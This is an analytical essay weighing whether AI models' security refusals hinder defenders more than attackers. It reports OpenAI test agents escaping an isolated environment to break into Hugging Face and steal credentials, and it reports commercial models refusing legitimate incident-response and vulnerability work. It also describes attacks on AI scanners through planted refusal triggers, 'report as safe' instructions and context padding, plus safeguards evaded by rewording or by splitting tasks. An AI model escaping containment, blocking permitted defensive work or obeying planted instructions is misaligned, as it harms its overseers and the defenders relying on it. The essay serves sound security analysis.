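Model developers accept that their filters block some defenders' security tests because the same filters are supposed to stop attackers. Many people who work in security think this trade-off has failed because attackers use other models.

*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the IT services company WWT, argues that blanket refusals on hosted models do little to stop determined attackers but reliably obstruct defenders. A refusal affects only people who use a model that refuses, and an attacker can pick one that doesn't or strip the safety tuning from an open-weight model. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier goes further. He argues that nothing can stop someone from using Kimi K3 for an attack now that anyone can download it, and that any lead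 US companies still have is only a few months.

The usual reply is that safeguards can be worthwhile without stopping every attacker. After a refusal, an attacker has to find another model and either set it up or pay for access, and may get less capable help. IBM, which sells security products, takes a similar position in *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats*. IBM's Jeff Crume expects some developers never to add safeguards, but the article still describes them as worth prioritising.

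The claim and the reply could each be right about different attackers. The balance depends on who gets refused and what they do next.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of a refusal during a real attack comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Automated agents broke into its systems between 9 and 13 July 2026, stole credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters. They left a log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which failed.

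Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to read this log. The models reconstructed the order of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The responders first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran the analysis on its own computers using GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

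Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (TechTarget, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's engineers as saying the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

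Most of these blocks were probably mistakes under Anthropic's published policy, which classes responding to a break-in as benign. The attack came after Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's filters and before it began relaxing its rules, so the same log might cause fewer blocks today.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest here, since it hosts open-weight models and advises defenders to keep one ready. It did not publish how many requests were refused or how much time it lost. But it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which makes its account more credible. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme.

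Most defenders couldn't have switched models so easily, as David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group whose services include incident response, points out in *The safety penalty* (2026). Hugging Face runs open-weight models as part of its business, but the hospital analyst may not have the hardware or expertise to run one during an attack.

### An unusual attacker

The attack itself fits the claim less well. Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it until 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could write exploits. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

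OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off for the test, so the attacker did face fewer restrictions than the defenders. But criminals could not have chosen to use the prototype, because only OpenAI had it. WWT acknowledges that the attack shows how capable a leading model becomes without refusals, which is why models have them.

OpenAI states in a heading of its technical report that the safeguards it uses for the public would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and detecting the attack might not have stopped it in time. If the conclusion is right, the incident illustrates both sides of the dispute. Safeguards obstructed the people investigating the attack, and similar safeguards might have caught the attack itself.

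The independent software developer Simon Willison drew a different lesson, calling the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software (Willison, 2026). His conclusion requires only that defenders did worse than they would have with full access, which Hugging Face's account supports. The conclusion doesn't depend on how the attacker got its model.

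### Complaints from people who do security work

Other complaints are anecdotes, and several come from companies that sell a remedy, but they still show what kinds of work the safeguards interrupt.

Soon after Fable 5's launch, the security specialist Matt Suiche complained that asking for secure code could get a user moved to a weaker model. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Suiche guesses that the filter reacts to keywords. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers are more complicated, but they could still behave like a keyword filter if their training examples link security vocabulary with attacks.

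In November, a software engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. This is almost the reverse of the Amazon researchers' experience in June. In a post about it, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer points out that criminals don't need anyone's approval, and objects to the terms of Anthropic's verification, especially the wait, the identity document and the loss of exemptions from data retention.

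According to TechTarget, staff at ExtraHop, which sells threat-detection software, tested AI agents by asking them to investigate whether someone was exploiting a known flaw in Windows. Many models refused when the request named the flaw. Most eventually completed the same investigation when it was described differently, but one major model refused every version. The task was defensive throughout, so the early refusals look like mistakes. ExtraHop didn't identify the models or give any counts, and its chief executive used the occasion to argue that defenders need to be free to switch between providers. TechTarget reports that security companies are now building products that make such switching possible.

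Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, reports that models may refuse to analyse how an attacker could use a flaw even when the researcher has the product owner's permission. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* relays a similar report from TechCrunch about people who look for ways to break into systems so that others can fix them. Some of these refusals follow Anthropic's policy and aren't mistakes.

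The technology investor David Sacks made the most widely repeated complaint, which also has the least supporting detail. He wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to. SiliconANGLE (2026) traces this to one developer, who put the cost of the work at $250. Sacks concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Alex Stamos had made a related argument to Axios in June, saying that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Sacks's reasoning is sound for tasks that a Chinese model does equally well, but it doesn't apply to attacks that only the strongest American models can carry out.

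No number of these accounts would show how often defenders get refused, because people whose requests go through rarely write about it. A refusal rate of 12.2% was measured in the student competition, but the models in that study are long out of date.

### Is the penalty worth paying?

Bianco calls the time and work that defenders lose to refusals the "safety penalty". He thinks the penalty was worth accepting when commercial models reasoned and programmed much better than open-weight ones. He argues that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap while the filters on commercial models have become stricter, so defenders increasingly accept the penalty without getting better help.

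This argument depends on the size of the gap, which varies with the task. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse Hugging Face's log, but Kimi K3 fell well short of the strongest models in the government tests of exploit development.

If open-weight models are adequate for much defensive work but not for the hardest attacks, refusals can hinder attackers more than defenders, a possibility Bianco doesn't consider. A defender who can run such a model loses mainly the time it takes to switch, while an attacker who needs a difficult exploit loses access to the models most likely to produce it. Bianco's argument is much stronger for defenders who can't switch, and it will become stronger for everyone if open-weight models catch up in exploit development.

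Security companies have responded by relying less on any one provider. Fifteen of them founded the Agentic SOC Alliance in July to design systems that can switch models when one refuses. Villamil (2026) reports in *Frontier AI gap drives CrowdStrike SafeMind security models* that CrowdStrike is developing its own security model with the chipmaker Nvidia. These companies benefit when customers believe that general models are unreliable for defence, but they also have more experience of refusals than almost anyone else.

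TechTarget reports that in tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped little. Even if models never refused requests, a hospital would therefore have a reason to use several, because any one of them would miss many flaws.

### Refusals that attackers want

An attacker can also try to turn a model's refusals against the defender. The security company ESET found an example in malware that a Russia-aligned group, UAC-0099, used against a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment, which is text that the computer ignores when it runs the program. The comment contained a request that models almost always refuse, on a subject unrelated to the malware.

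WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026), published on ESET's website, describes the technique. ESET believes the attackers wanted an AI scanner to reach the comment, refuse, and stop before reading the malicious part of the file. The file was meant to install more malware. According to Markovic's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), the group has previously passed its targets to Sandworm, a hacking group with links to Russian military intelligence.

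ESET reported an attempt to use this trick but did not report that any scanner missed the malware. Whether the trick works depends largely on what the scanning software does when the model refuses. If the software treats a file without a verdict as clean, the malware gets through. If it isolates the file and alerts the hospital analyst, the comment makes the malware easier to notice, because an ordinary program has no reason to contain such a request. The scanner's designers can make it isolate the file and send the alert without help from the model's developer.

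Attackers have also exploited weaknesses other than safety tuning. Some have planted instructions that tell the model to report a file as safe, and others have filled a file with so much repeated text that the model can't process the rest. Both attacks could work even on a model that never refused anything, because models don't reliably separate the material they inspect from the instructions they should follow.

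Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Help Net Security that defenders should combine AI with other methods, such as watching what a program does when it runs. ESET sells products that work this way, but the advice is still good, because comments in a program's code don't affect a system that observes its behaviour.

### Refusals that reveal flaws

CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that safeguards meant to keep models from helping attackers can also point defenders towards problems in their systems. For example, if a model reviews a hundred files and a filter stops it on the next one, that file may contain something an attacker could use.

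A blocked review is a stronger hint that a file is flawed if the filter rarely blocks reviews of safe code. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a program's 1,000 files contain a serious flaw, and the filter blocks the review of 16 flawed files and 49 safe ones. About one in four of the 65 blocked files then has a flaw, compared with one in 50 overall. It would help the analyst to check those 65 first, but checking only those would miss the other four flawed files.

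A block doesn't identify the flaw. It may not indicate how serious the flaw is either, because the filters in Saebo and colleagues' test were poor at separating lower-risk from higher-risk proofs of concept.

Attackers can read the same hint when they have the code, as they do for any open-source program. A block reveals more as the filter becomes more accurate, which is a problem for developers. A filter that stopped only the reviews of flawed files would identify every flawed file. Fable 5's wide safety margin annoyed many programmers, but it made this leak less useful.

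### What attackers use

The best recent evidence about attackers comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that sells no security products. On 24 November 2026, it reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's explanation that attackers are running automated hacking tools, which red teams developed for authorised tests, with cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

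A provider's filters can block requests from an attacker who buys access through an illegal reseller, because those requests still go to the provider's servers, but they can't block anything when the attacker runs an open model.

The trade in resold access also suggests that some attackers will pay for commercial models even though open models are free to download. They may be paying for greater ability, or resold access may cost less than the hardware needed to run a large open model. The NCSC's explanation, as Martin reports it, doesn't include figures for how many attackers use each route.

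The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more flaws with the help of AI, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The agency's point helps to explain this difference. Attackers seem to have used AI mainly to work faster on old weaknesses, which doesn't require a leading model, so refusals by the strongest models probably prevent few attacks of this kind.

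Claude's safeguards failed against GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign whose operators split the work into harmless-looking parts. The operators chose a commercial model despite its filters, at a time when open-weight alternatives were weaker, so attackers do not always avoid such models. Because the work ran on Anthropic's servers, the company had a record of it and could investigate and warn others. When an attacker uses a downloaded model, the developer has no such record.

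Bianco writes that state-backed groups moved to their own unrestricted models after companies banned them from commercial ones, but he gives no source for this. If he is right, the bans changed which models the attackers used, but we would still need to know how much worse the replacements were. Developers' threat reports can't tell us this because they cover only accounts that the developer caught and closed, leaving out attackers who went unnoticed or never tried commercial models.

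In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit powerful hacking models to well-meaning users.

### Which attackers lose most from a refusal?

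Skilled attackers can make up for a weaker model. Schneier cites the Czech company Aisle, which reproduced the vulnerability-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos with a smaller, cheaper model and more sophisticated software around it. Building such software takes expertise, so an expert team loses relatively little when the best models refuse.

An unskilled attacker depends much more on the model. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) explains why such people are a particular worry. Most doctors know how to poison someone, but few do, partly because the long training that teaches the skill also teaches professional ethics. A person who gets the ability from a model has had no such training. If refusals by the strongest models prevent any attacks, those are probably mostly attacks by unskilled users.

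Even this group can often find help elsewhere. Someone who wants a fraudulent email can try another chatbot in a minute, and in the Reuters test a little persuasion was usually enough to get past a refusal. Refusals are a bigger obstacle for an unskilled attacker trying to break into a well-defended network, who would need a model that can do nearly all the work and would struggle to find another.

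A refusal that only delays an attacker can still be useful. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. An attacker who spends a week setting up another model loses some of that advantage, and a hospital may install an important patch in the meantime. The delay helps much less if the attacker can then use the new model for every later attack.

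### The missing number

To compare the harm to defenders with the benefit, one would need to know how many attacks refusals prevent. A simple estimate is:

*attacks prevented* = *a* × *r* × (1 − *s*) × *v*

Here *a* is the number of attackers who ask a model with safeguards for help, and *r* is the share of them that it refuses. The share of refused attackers who get equally good help elsewhere is *s*, and *v* is the share of the rest who would have succeeded with the model's help but fail without it.

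Suppose that 10,000 attackers ask, the model refuses 80% of them, and *v* is 5%. All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on *s*:

| Refused attackers who get equal help elsewhere | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 90% | 40 |
| 99% | 4 |

People who think refusals are useless in effect assume that *s* is close to 100%, while those who defend refusals assume it is well below that. No account from either side measures it. The value also differs between tasks, since it must be very high for phishing emails and lower for difficult exploits.

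Developers could partly answer this question by studying their records of accounts they later confirmed as malicious and reporting how often a refusal ended the attempt, led to a reworded request, or came just before the account became inactive. They can't see whether a user who left switched to another company's model.

Investigators could record which model an attacker used, although this is hard to establish from the victim's side. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and still couldn't identify the model. Illegal resellers' customer records and computers that police seize from attackers would be better sources. Resellers' prices would also help, because if attackers regularly pay much more for a commercial model than it costs to run an open one, they presumably consider the commercial model better.

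An experiment could measure the effect more directly. Researchers could ask testers of varying skill to break into a practice network. One group would use a commercial model with its filters off. The other would use the same model with its filters on, but could switch to any open-weight model after a refusal. The difference in success and speed between the groups would show how much refusals hinder an attacker who can switch models.

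It is easier to measure how much refusals hinder defenders than how much they hinder attackers. Bianco recommends that organisations track how often their models refuse. If organisations also recorded the time they lost and whether another model completed the task, and pooled the results, the evidence would no longer depend on angry posts and one well-known intrusion.

### How far does the evidence support the claim?

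There is good evidence that safeguards obstruct real defensive work, which Anthropic admits and Hugging Face experienced during an attack. There is also good evidence that attackers can get capable models with few restrictions, and the NCSC has found them doing so. Refusals may still hinder some attackers, though. The trade in resold access, the weaker results of open models on difficult exploits and the attackers' choice of Claude in 2025 all suggest that commercial models have given some attackers an advantage that less restricted models did not.

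The claim is most convincing for tasks like Hugging Face's. The attackers already had the commands in the log, so a model that explained them would have given an attacker little new information, while the responders needed the explanation urgently. The claim is least convincing for new exploits against well-defended systems, where the strongest models still have an advantage and a single success could do great harm. A developer that accepted both points would let its models analyse past attacks for almost anyone and keep its strictest filters for requests to create new attacks.
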